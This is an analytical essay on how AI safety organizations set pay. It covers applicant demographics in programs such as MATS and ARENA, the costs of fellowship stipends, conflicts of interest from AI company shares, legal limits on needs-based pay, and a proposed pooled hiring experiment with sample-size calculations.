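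MATS, a training program, published more recent figures in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which covers applicants to four rounds of its research fellowship. Across all four rounds, 8.2 percent of the men and 7.8 percent of the women met the mentors' standard. Among applicants who gave their gender, women made up 24 percent in the earliest round and 31 percent in summer 2026. If MATS is typical, the field is mostly male because fewer women apply, and selection adds little to the imbalance.

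It is less clear whether applicants are becoming more or less academic. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 percent over four rounds, then fell to 8 percent in summer 2026. But the summer 2026 figures cover only three quarters of applicants, so missing answers may explain part of the drop. ARENA, a five-week London course in the machine learning skills that safety work requires, had 26 people finish in June 2026, 12 of whom had doctorates or were working toward one. They came from the UK, the EU, the US, Canada, India and Argentina.

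The closest data on class covers effective altruists, many of whom don't work on AI. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 11.5 percent of respondents living in the US said they were in the first generation of their family to attend university, compared with about a third of all American students in 2011–12. In the UK the figure was 20.5 percent of respondents. Few respondents said that money or job insecurity had often worried their families when they were children, but Rethink Priorities had no comparable figure for the general population. Parents' education is also only a rough guide to their wealth.

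Organizations can ask staff about money directly. Animal Charity Evaluators' *2024 Staff Diversity Survey Results* includes questions about whether employees are parents or carers and where they place themselves on a standard scale of social status. A safety organization would also need to ask about childhood, because a well-paid researcher from a poor family and one from a rich family might now choose the same point on the scale. An organization with ten employees would struggle to publish the answers without revealing whose they were.

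### Paying for the first year

People often enter AI safety through a short training program, and some programs are much easier to afford than others. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, one applicant's notes (yeedrag, 2025), lists a program called MARS as unpaid. MATS offered $5,000 a month in autumn 2026. Anthropic pays its research fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes an Australian course that people can take while keeping their jobs.

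| Program | Format | Money |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | Online after two weeks in Cambridge | Unpaid |
| TARA | 14 weeks of Saturdays in Sydney or Melbourne | Refundable deposit of A$150 |
| ARENA | Five weeks in London | Housing provided |
| MATS | Ten weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Anthropic Fellows | Research with company mentors | About $16,700 a month |

After its summer 2023 program, which paid $40 an hour, MATS asked alumni for the smallest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35 percent would have attended without a stipend. MATS then cut the stipend to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which 85 percent of the alumni would have accepted. The savings paid for about 18 more places.

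When MATS asked some alumni why their figures were so low, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food. The 35 percent may therefore not have been the most committed people in the program, as a defender of low pay might assume. MATS also points out that the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. About 15 percent of the alumni said they would have needed more than the new rate, and they may well have had the least to fall back on.

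Even so, the cut may have helped some people without money. There were 63 places that winter, but there would have been only about 45 at the old rate. An applicant who could barely manage on $4,800 a month therefore had a better chance of getting in.

Some people accept a low stipend as an investment. A respondent in the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders* thought most fellowships act as internship programs for AI companies. Someone who expects to earn $350,000 next year can sensibly spend their savings on a fellowship this year, whether or not they care about safety.

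Researchers who work independently on short grants have to support themselves until the money arrives. One applicant told the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), which makes such grants, that they had applied in late April and emailed twice over four months without a reply. The fund apologized. It had also put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants that met its standard, because it was unsure of its own income.

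This delay was probably unusual. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the fund's median response time over an earlier period as 29 days. But applicants can't know in advance how long they will wait, and someone who spends $4,000 a month needs $16,000 to get through four months.

Lacking even a small sum can stop people from pursuing safety work. Manifund's *Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision* is a request from a would-be safety researcher in Buenos Aires for $4,000, less than one month's stipend at MATS, to cover two months' living costs and a reserve. An applicant with $4,000 in savings could have gone to the same interviews without requesting funding.

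### Moving and changing careers with children

Free housing makes a program in London affordable for one person, but a partner's job or a child's school can still keep someone from attending. Eight of the 35 people ARENA selected for its 2026 course could not attend because of personal circumstances. ARENA doesn't say what these were, so some may have had nothing to do with money or family.

TARA was meant for people who can't pause their careers or leave their families for months. It accepted 21 of 46 applicants, including full-time software engineers, and 19 finished. Participants studied about three and a half hours a week on top of the Saturday sessions. Parents of young children may find that difficult, though probably less so than five weeks abroad. Volunteer staff and free venues helped keep the cost to about A$900 per participant.

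Experienced professionals seem to find it particularly hard to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, averaging 15 years' experience in fields such as law and operations, who called the move their most complicated career change. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to ask established people to quit their jobs and take a "massive pay cut" for a three-month fellowship with no guarantee of work afterward.

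Suppose a recent graduate and an engineer with two children both join a ten-week program that pays $5,000 a month with free housing and meals. Ignoring tax, each receives about $11,500, then spends three months looking for a job. The graduate spends $1,000 a month during the program and $3,000 a month after it, about $11,300 in total, and roughly breaks even. The engineer's family needs $9,000 a month for its mortgage, food and childcare, or about $47,700 over the same period. If the engineer was the only earner, the family needs about $36,000 in savings to cover the difference.

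A good salary at the end would help the family rebuild those savings, but it wouldn't pay the mortgage in the meantime. The respondent who compared fellowships to internships also thought recruiting experienced people who can lead organizations is much more important than recruiting juniors. If that's right, the current stipends work better for juniors than for the people the field needs most.

### Networks, visas and universities

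Pay is only one possible reason for the field's makeup. The low share of first-generation students among American effective altruists, for instance, can be explained without salaries. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents had disproportionately attended elite universities, and that only about 15 percent of Harvard students are the first in their family to go to college. A movement that recruited mainly at elite universities would have few first-generation members even if all its jobs paid well.

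Personal connections matter too. MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted selection better than any other type of reference. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the program with improving their skills, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and mostly attracted successful alumni, but an equally skilled person outside the program would not have a mentor's reference.

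Money and connections can therefore reinforce each other. Someone who can't afford an unpaid first program doesn't meet the people who write references, and may later lose a well-paid job to someone who could afford the program. The employer would see enough applicants and no sign that pay had ever been an obstacle.

Visa rules can exclude even people who have plenty of money. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, can't quit to spend six months on independent research, because the visa requires a sponsoring employer. Sponsors must also pay at least the prevailing wage for the job, so a nonprofit that pays far below market may be unable to sponsor anyone.

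Comparing safety nonprofits with the safety teams at AI companies would help separate the effect of pay from that of networks and universities. Both recruit from much the same networks and universities, but the companies usually pay more. If nonprofit staff came from noticeably richer families than company staff, pay would be a likely reason. If their family backgrounds were similar, networks and universities would probably matter more. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

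### Former company staff with shares

Researchers who joined an AI company early may now be able to afford to take any nonprofit salary. Without other income, the researcher with two offers needs a commitment of 0.68 to choose the $200,000 nonprofit job. If they have $4 million from selling company shares and draw 3 percent of it a year, the threshold falls to 0.41. With $40 million, it falls to 0.09, so almost any preference for the nonprofit is enough.

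When people can accept low pay because they earned a lot at an AI company, low pay selects for wealth, as its critics say, but not necessarily for family wealth. Someone who grew up poor and joined Anthropic in 2022 may now be richer than most colleagues who grew up with money. A nonprofit that hires such people could end up with staff from more varied class backgrounds but fewer former employers.

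Former company researchers bring valuable experience. They may know how much testing happens before a release, which internal results are never made public, and what a team is likely to skip under deadline pressure. An evaluator who has only seen finished models from outside would struggle to learn this, though confidentiality agreements may limit how much former company researchers can share.

If they still hold the shares, though, their work can affect their wealth. Suppose an evaluator keeps 50,000 Anthropic shares worth $83 each, or $4.15 million. If a damaging report lowers the price by 5 percent, the evaluator loses $207,500, more than a year's salary at a nonprofit that pays $200,000. The evaluator also has a reason to be harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic. Most evaluators would not falsify a result over this, but they often have to decide whether an ambiguous finding deserves another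 month of work, and a small bias in those decisions would be very hard to detect.

The usual remedies are for employees to disclose their shares, stay out of work that affects the shares' value, or sell them. Disclosure lets readers discount a report but doesn't improve it. A nonprofit can easily keep one evaluator away from Anthropic's models, but if its six best evaluators all came from Anthropic, it may have nobody left to test those models. Selling works best, but agreements made before the November offering temporarily prevent many earlier holders from selling, and a large sale can bring a large tax bill.

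People who plan to give their Anthropic shares away still have a conflict of interest, because a higher share price means a larger gift. A nonprofit whose donors hold shares has the same conflict, because its budget depends on Anthropic's share price even if its evaluators own no shares.

Companies can also use equity to influence former employees. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticized the company. A person who gave up valuable equity to speak freely would show much stronger commitment than one who sold it all and then took a low salary.

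### Whether a narrow staff overlooks risks

Some people worry that researchers with similar backgrounds will overlook the same dangers. Others reply that an employer should hire the people with the most skill and the best judgment, whatever their backgrounds. An example with three testers shows what the disagreement depends on.

Suppose an AI model has 100 flaws and the first tester finds 60. A second tester is just as good but trained in the same place, so they miss mostly the same flaws and find only 10 of the remaining 40, bringing the total to 70. A third tester is less skilled and would find only 50 flaws alone, but their experience is so different that the flaws they find are unrelated to the ones the first tester found. Hiring the third instead of the second would uncover 20 of the remaining 40, bringing the total to 80. The second would be the better hire only if the third would find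 fewer than 25 flaws alone.

Differences between people can thus matter more than skill, but only if they affect which flaws each person misses. Berg and colleagues offer a little evidence that background affects researchers' views. The men and women in their survey disagreed about some basic questions, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. But 84 percent of respondents were male, so the comparison involves only about 20 women. More than 55 percent of respondents wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary, and respondents generally thought current research covers the plausible approaches poorly. None of this shows that a more varied staff would find more dangers, and the published results don't compare researchers by class.

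For many safety tasks, a person's training and work history seem likely to matter more than their parents' income. A team of programmers testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably needs a microbiologist, who could come from any class background. Class could matter more in policy work, where someone who has worked in a warehouse or a care home may be quicker to see how staff would get around a safety rule that slows them down.

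The reply about skill assumes that employers can measure it, and MATS's experience suggests they can do so only roughly. Applicants who did well on a standard programming test were more likely to get in, but their scores did not predict how mentors later rated their work. This may partly be because mentors rated only admitted applicants. In the winter 2023–24 program, 40 percent of those accepted had perfect scores, so the test could hardly distinguish among them. But even the whole application predicted ratings poorly, explaining 8 to 34 percent of the variation in three rounds. When two finalists look about equally good, an employer loses very little by choosing the one whose experience the team lacks.

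Paying more would not necessarily make the research more varied. MATS chose its mentors first and selected scholars to suit them, and 52 percent of the presentations in its winter 2023–24 program were about interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. It planned to correct this by choosing different mentors. ARENA's 2026 participants included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, but nearly half of all participants had or were working toward a doctorate. Higher pay may bring in people who could not otherwise afford the work, but an employer who wants them to look for different dangers must also let them choose different questions.

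## Choosing a pay policy and testing it

A safety organization that can afford market salaries should usually pay them and look for commitment in other ways. One that can't should take a fixed percentage off the market rate for each role, because a low flat salary loses almost everyone with a strong outside offer. Needs-based pay suits small organizations whose salaries are low enough to cause hardship. These recommendations rest on a simple model and on evidence from other fields, so employers should test their policies. Most hire too few people to do this alone and would have to pool their data.

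### Five policies and the same thousand people

An employer with a flat low scale pays everyone the same modest salary. One with a fixed percentage cut pays everyone, say, 30 percent less than they could earn elsewhere. Needs-based pay depends on what each employee needs to live on. An employer can also pay market salaries and either invite staff to give some of the money back or assess candidates' values directly.

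Suppose half of 1,000 qualified researchers could earn $200,000 elsewhere and half could earn $400,000. As in the earlier examples, all amounts are after tax, commitment is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one person in five has $150,000 a year of other income. The needs-based employer pays $75,000 to people with other income and $150,000 to everyone else. The last column gives the total yearly pay for 20 staff, 10 with each outside offer and 4 with other income.

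| Policy | Accept, of 1,000 | Accept, of the 500 with $400,000 offers | Share with other income | Average commitment | Pay for 20 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $150,000 | 417 | 47 | 30% | 0.65 | $3.0 million |
| 30% below market | 671 | 333 | 23% | 0.66 | $4.2 million |
| Needs-based | 359 | 18 | 19% | 0.67 | $2.7 million |
| Market pay | 1,000 | 500 | 20% | 0.50 | $6.0 million |

The flat salary and the 30 percent discount attract people with almost the same average commitment. But the discount attracts seven times as many researchers with $400,000 offers, and 39 of the 47 who accept the flat salary have other income. The discount costs $1.2 million a year more than the flat salary for 20 staff, which seems reasonable if the organization needs senior people.

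Even at a 30 percent discount, the job is easier to accept for people with money. Someone with a $300,000 offer and $150,000 of other income needs a commitment of 0.22, compared with 0.36 for anyone without other income.

Needs-based pay removes the flat scale's bias toward people with other income, but it attracts even fewer people with strong job offers elsewhere. This is a serious drawback for an organization that competes with AI companies for staff, but it matters less to a charity whose staff could earn only slightly more elsewhere.

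With $6 million, the employer could hire 20 people at market rates or 28 at the discounted rate. The eight extra researchers might easily do more good than the wider choice of candidates that market pay would attract, provided the employer can find eight more worth hiring.

| Policy | Whom it keeps out | How it can fail | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat low scale | People with strong offers or high expenses | Senior jobs go mostly to people with money | Finalists decline over pay |
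| Fixed percentage | People with little commitment, especially those without other income | The market benchmark goes out of date | Staff get offers far above their benchmark |
| Needs-based pay | People with strong offers | Staff feel unable to ask for enough | Requests are similar despite different circumstances |
| Market pay, voluntary giving back | Nobody, if funds allow | Giving becomes a loyalty test | Everyone gives a similar share |
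| Market pay, direct assessment | People who do badly in the assessment | Candidates learn the expected answers | Scores don't predict later work |

### How much to adjust pay for other income

An employer could in principle set each salary so that other income gave nobody an advantage. Take a nonprofit with a base salary of $150,000 and candidates who could all earn $300,000 elsewhere. A candidate without other income has to give up half their income. For a candidate with other income y to face the same threshold, the salary w has to satisfy

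(300,000 + y) / (w + y) = 2

so

w = 150,000 − y/2

The employer should therefore reduce pay by half of the person's other income. If the standard salary is $300,000, a researcher with $150,000 a year from investments would get a salary of $225,000, and their total income would be $375,000 instead of $450,000.

Deducting all of the other income would leave this researcher with no salary. Their total income would fall by two thirds, and the threshold would rise from 0.69 to 1.10, so the employer would demand more commitment from better-off people than from everyone else.

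More generally, the deduction is other income multiplied by the percentage by which the base salary falls below the outside offer. An employer who pays 30 percent below market should deduct 30 cents for every dollar of other income, so the same researcher would get $165,000 instead of $210,000.

The rule also applies to unavoidable expenses. A parent who spends $50,000 a year on childcare would need $25,000 on top of the $150,000 base to face the same threshold as a colleague without children. If the employer covered the full $50,000, the parent's threshold would fall to 0.51. An employer that wants to hire more parents might reasonably do that.

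These figures depend on using the logarithm. With the alternative formula, −1/c, the researcher with investments should get $30,000 instead of $75,000. Nobody knows which formula fits AI researchers better, so no employer should use this method to set salaries to the nearest thousand dollars.

Existing needs-based pay policies mostly adjust for expenses and ignore savings. The Sustainable Economies Law Center, a US legal nonprofit, sets the base salary so that a published estimate of local living costs equals 70 percent of it, with a minimum of $72,502. If living costs are $56,000, the base salary is $80,000. The Law Center then adds the estimated cost of children and other dependents, but adds less if someone else helps support them. If it can't afford the yearly increase, it can consider raising the percentage. Raising it to 73 percent would reduce the $80,000 base salary to about $76,700.

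This formula would give a lawyer with $2 million in savings the same base salary as a lawyer with none. It stops people with children from being worse off, but people with family money keep most of their advantage.

The Public Interest Research Centre, a charity in Wales, pays everyone the same core salary and adds money for dependents or for living in a city. Staff who have experienced discrimination can request more without giving details. According to KVIA's *Needs-based salaries are upending workplace norms*, the lowest-paid employee has 30 years' experience and oversees finance, governance and IT. A safety organization with the same policy would probably find it hard to keep an experienced engineer.

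Animal Charity Evaluators decided against needs-based pay, partly because the line between a need and a want is subjective and staff would have to negotiate over it. The Law Center's formula avoids most of this negotiation but can miss unusual needs. AIM avoids it by letting staff name their own salary. That works only if people feel able to ask, so AIM's executives have shared their own requests as examples, which should help but also gives staff figures to copy.

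### Privacy and the law

A US employer that paid people less if they had other income would have to ask questions that employers normally avoid. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, warns in *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Marital Status or Number of Children* that questions about an applicant's children, childcare or spouse's job may count as evidence of intent to discriminate. Employers can ask these questions after a candidate has accepted an offer, if they need the answers for insurance or another legitimate business purpose. UNC Charlotte's *Guidelines for Interviewing Job Applicants* is stricter and lists no acceptable question about an applicant's finances.

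Equal pay law is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a man and a woman do the same research job. She gets $75,000 because her husband earns $150,000, while he gets $150,000 because his wife has no income. EEOC's *The Equal Pay Act* (2020) states that being "head of household" has nothing to do with a job's requirements or how well someone does it. An employer who uses it to justify unequal pay can expect close scrutiny. The practice isn't banned outright, but an employer who lost the case would have to raise her salary and could not lower his. Benefits count as wages too, so calling part of his pay a family allowance would not help.

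A percentage discount can also cause legal trouble if it depends on each person's own offers. If companies offer women less than they offer equally good men, taking 30 percent off every offer preserves the difference. The employer could instead take 30 percent off a single benchmark for each role. It would then not need to see offer letters, although anyone with an unusually good offer would take a larger cut.

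Under rules the European Union adopted in 2023, employers must tell candidates the starting salary or pay range before the interview, cannot ask about past pay, and must set pay by objective, gender-neutral criteria, according to the European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women*. If a worker presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. An employer that sets pay by need might struggle to convince a court that need is an objective and gender-neutral criterion.

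National Law Review notes that the minimum requirements apply to employers of every size. Member states had to write them into national law by June 2026, but most missed the deadline. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) counted only five that had fully done so by September. Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) reports that Spain's version took effect on November 19. An organization with staff in several countries may therefore need separate legal advice for each.

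### Inviting staff to give money back

The Law Center also lets employees give up part of their salary and direct the money to another organization. Employees first discuss the proposal with a group of colleagues, and the finance group then decides whether the donation serves the Law Center's charitable purposes. These checks exist partly because the waived pay might otherwise count as the employee's income.

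A safety nonprofit could pay market salaries and offer the same option. Low pay would then keep nobody out, but the employer could not rely on saving much. If half of the 20 staff in the earlier example gave back 20 percent of their salaries, the yearly bill would fall from $6.0 million to $5.4 million, which is still $1.2 million more than with the 30 percent discount.

A committed researcher may also donate nothing. Someone who would have accepted $210,000 to work at the nonprofit might be paid $300,000 and save the difference in case the nonprofit loses its funding. A colleague with a large inheritance might give back $90,000 without having to spend any less. A director who ranked staff by their donations would partly be ranking them by wealth again.

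Privacy matters because staff may feel they have to give if their manager can see who does. The Law Center's system can't be fully private, since colleagues discuss each proposal. An employer could instead ask its payroll provider to report only the total, but it would still need someone independent to check where the money goes.

Another reason for restraint on pay, according to the Law Center, is that people on ordinary incomes may not want to donate toward salaries much higher than their own. A safety nonprofit that depends on small donors should take this seriously, while one with a few wealthy funders can ask them whether they object to higher salaries.

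### Assessing values directly

An employer that pays market salaries needs another way to find committed people, but its assessment doesn't have to be very accurate to select for commitment as well as a pay cut does. In the example, the 30 percent discount raised average commitment from 0.50 to 0.66. An employer that paid market rates and hired the top-scoring fifth of a large pool would get about the same result if scores correlated with commitment at 0.4. With a correlation of 0.2, the average would be 0.58. The assessment also wouldn't favor people with other income, unless money helped them score well.

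Researchers have studied hiring methods for decades, but mostly to see whether they predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed this research in 2022 and found structured interviews predicted performance best on average. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way. Work sample tests, in which candidates do a piece of the job, also predicted performance well. Measures tied to a specific job generally did better than general measures of ability or personality.

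Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists average correlations with performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for integrity tests. With a correlation of 0.42, a candidate in the top half on interview scores has about a 64 percent chance of being in the top half on performance. The equivalent chance for work samples is about 61 percent.

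The correlations for structured interviews also varied more across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.09 for work samples. In the worst tenth of settings, the correlation would be below about 0.18 for interviews and 0.21 for work samples. A small nonprofit that has never checked how well its own interviews predict performance might therefore do better to rely on a good work sample.

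The older figures were higher, and the standard estimate for work samples was 0.54. If an employer hires only people who did well on a test, all its employees have high scores, so the scores correlate weakly with performance even when the test is good. Researchers correct for this by adjusting the correlation upward. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had made the same large correction to studies of existing employees, which were about 80 percent of the total, though employers had mostly chosen those employees by other methods. Critics replied that the correction can matter in those studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but say it matters only if the employer was very selective and used a method very similar to the one under study.

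Combining several methods makes up for some of the loss. Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation with performance of 0.47 across all combinations of five common measures, compared with 0.51 using the older figures.

This evidence does not show that interviews can predict commitment with a correlation of 0.4. A safety researcher can get excellent performance ratings while avoiding questions that would embarrass a funder. Interviews probably predict commitment less well than performance, and if so, an employer will need to combine several kinds of evidence.

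### Whether candidates can fake their values

Most candidates misrepresent themselves in interviews at least to some degree, according to *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020). *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of undergraduate job candidates do so. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites an experiment in which 81 percent of people told at least one lie in a 15-minute interview, and says interviewers can hardly detect faking.

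These figures include small exaggerations as well as serious lies, so they don't mean interviews are worthless. The 0.42 correlation comes from interviews in which many candidates presumably exaggerated. But candidates can fake concern about AI risk more easily than the ability to write code, so faking is probably a bigger problem when an employer is assessing values.

Levashina and Campion argue in *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* that structured interviews give candidates fewer chances to distort their answers, but that some features of structure may increase faking. For example, if an organization asks every candidate the same question about why AI safety matters, later candidates may hear about it and prepare.

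Questionnaires have the same weakness. Kim and Kim (2016), in *Social Desirability Bias in Measuring Public Service Motivation*, used a list experiment to test whether people in Korea exaggerate their wish to serve the public. This method lets people answer without revealing their view of any one statement. Some respondents see a list of ordinary statements and report only how many they agree with. Others do the same with a list that adds a statement about public service. For example, if the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 percent of people agree with the added statement. If 80 percent agree when asked directly, the direct question overstates agreement by about 20 percentage points.

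Kim and Kim found that people did exaggerate, and that respondents in their forties and fifties, conservatives, Protestants and people with no religion did so more than others. An employer that hired by questionnaire score could therefore favor the groups that exaggerate most. Job applicants also have a stronger reason to give flattering answers than the Korean survey respondents did.

Accepting a pay cut is harder to fake than an interview answer, which is the best argument for keeping salaries modestly below market. But other evidence is also hard to fake and doesn't require candidates to give up money. An employer could ask former colleagues for an example of the candidate reporting an unwelcome result. It could also look at which problems the candidate worked on before safety jobs paid well, although people with money can more easily afford to work on unpopular problems.

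A work sample can also test judgment. An employer could give candidates two days to write a report on an AI model's test results, which would contain a hidden mistake that makes the model look safer than it is. A careless candidate might miss the mistake, and one who wanted to please might mention it only in an appendix. Candidates will be on their best behavior because they know it's a test, so a good report is weaker evidence than a bad one. The employer should pay for the two days so that the assessment doesn't favor people who can afford to work for nothing.

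### Designing a hiring test

A group of safety organizations could run a recruitment experiment involving people who would have to turn down an AI company, which the experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia did not. They would pair similar vacancies, such as two research engineer jobs in the same city, and toss a coin to decide which to advertise at $300,000 and which at $150,000. All candidates for the same vacancy would see the same salary.

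A small test can reliably detect selection for wealth only if the pay gap is large. Among the 1,000 researchers who could all earn $300,000 elsewhere, a 30 percent pay cut raised the share with other income only from 20 to 23 percent. A test would need about 2,900 people per group to detect that difference reliably. A 50 percent cut raised the share to 33 percent, which would take about 180 people per group to detect. If a small study of a 30 percent cut found no effect on wealth, critics of low pay would have little reason to change their minds.

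When people start work, the organizations could raise the lower salaries to $300,000. Both groups would then earn the same, so any difference in their work would have to come from who accepted the job. This would also avoid paying men and women differently for equal work. But the field is small, and applicants would soon learn to expect the raise. To study retention, the organizations would also need to leave some of the lower salaries unchanged, which a lawyer should approve.

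An outside researcher should survey everyone who applied, including those who declined an offer, and ask about two things:

- the best outside offer they had or could realistically get
- how much they could draw on from savings, shares, family or a partner before they applied

The wording "before they applied" matters because a low salary can make people start relying on a partner. Employers would see only anonymous totals. The researcher would use a private code for each person to connect their answers with later performance and retention. If possible, the survey should also reach people the organizations invited to apply but who never did.

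Suppose 30 percent of the people hired at the higher salary relied on other income, and the organizations want to know whether the lower salary raises this to 45 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent significance level, which means that if there were no real effect, the test would wrongly find one 5 percent of the time. The usual target for power is 80 percent, meaning that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The number of people needed in each group is about

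n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.45, n is about 160 per group, or 320 people in total. An organization that hires five people a year would need 64 years to hire that many. Twenty such organizations pooling their hires could do it in a little over three years.

Surveying applicants would be faster, but it would measure only who applies and not who accepts. People who apply for the same vacancy also tend to resemble one another, so each additional answer adds less information. If 20 applicants answered for each vacancy and their answers had a correlation of 0.05, the test would need about 310 respondents from 16 vacancies at each salary. The same 20 organizations could advertise these vacancies within a few months.

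Other outcomes need similar or larger samples. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in performance ratings takes about 175 people per group, and detecting a drop in two-year retention from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290. Performance raters should not know which salary the employee saw.

Commitment is the hardest outcome to test because nobody can measure it well. Suppose the lower salary raised average commitment by 0.16, as the 30 percent discount did in the example. Detecting this would take 50 people per group with a perfect measure, but about 310 per group with a measure that correlated only 0.4 with true commitment. It would be worth combining scores from work samples, references and past choices before the test starts, so that the organizations don't spend three years collecting data only to find they can't answer the main question.

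A candidate who sees both advertisements may apply only for the better-paid job. The two groups of applicants would then differ because candidates chose between vacancies, which would not happen if every safety organization paid the same. Spreading the vacancies across cities and months would reduce this problem. The participants should also agree beforehand on how they would respond to each result. For example, they might all raise pay if the higher salary attracted more qualified applicants and average commitment fell by less than 0.05.

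Before joining such a group, an organization can start recording every finalist's outside offer and any reason for declining, in the same format other employers use. Some problems will be obvious without data on 320 people. AIM, for example, kept losing its preferred candidates over about £5,000, which was enough reason to try offering more.
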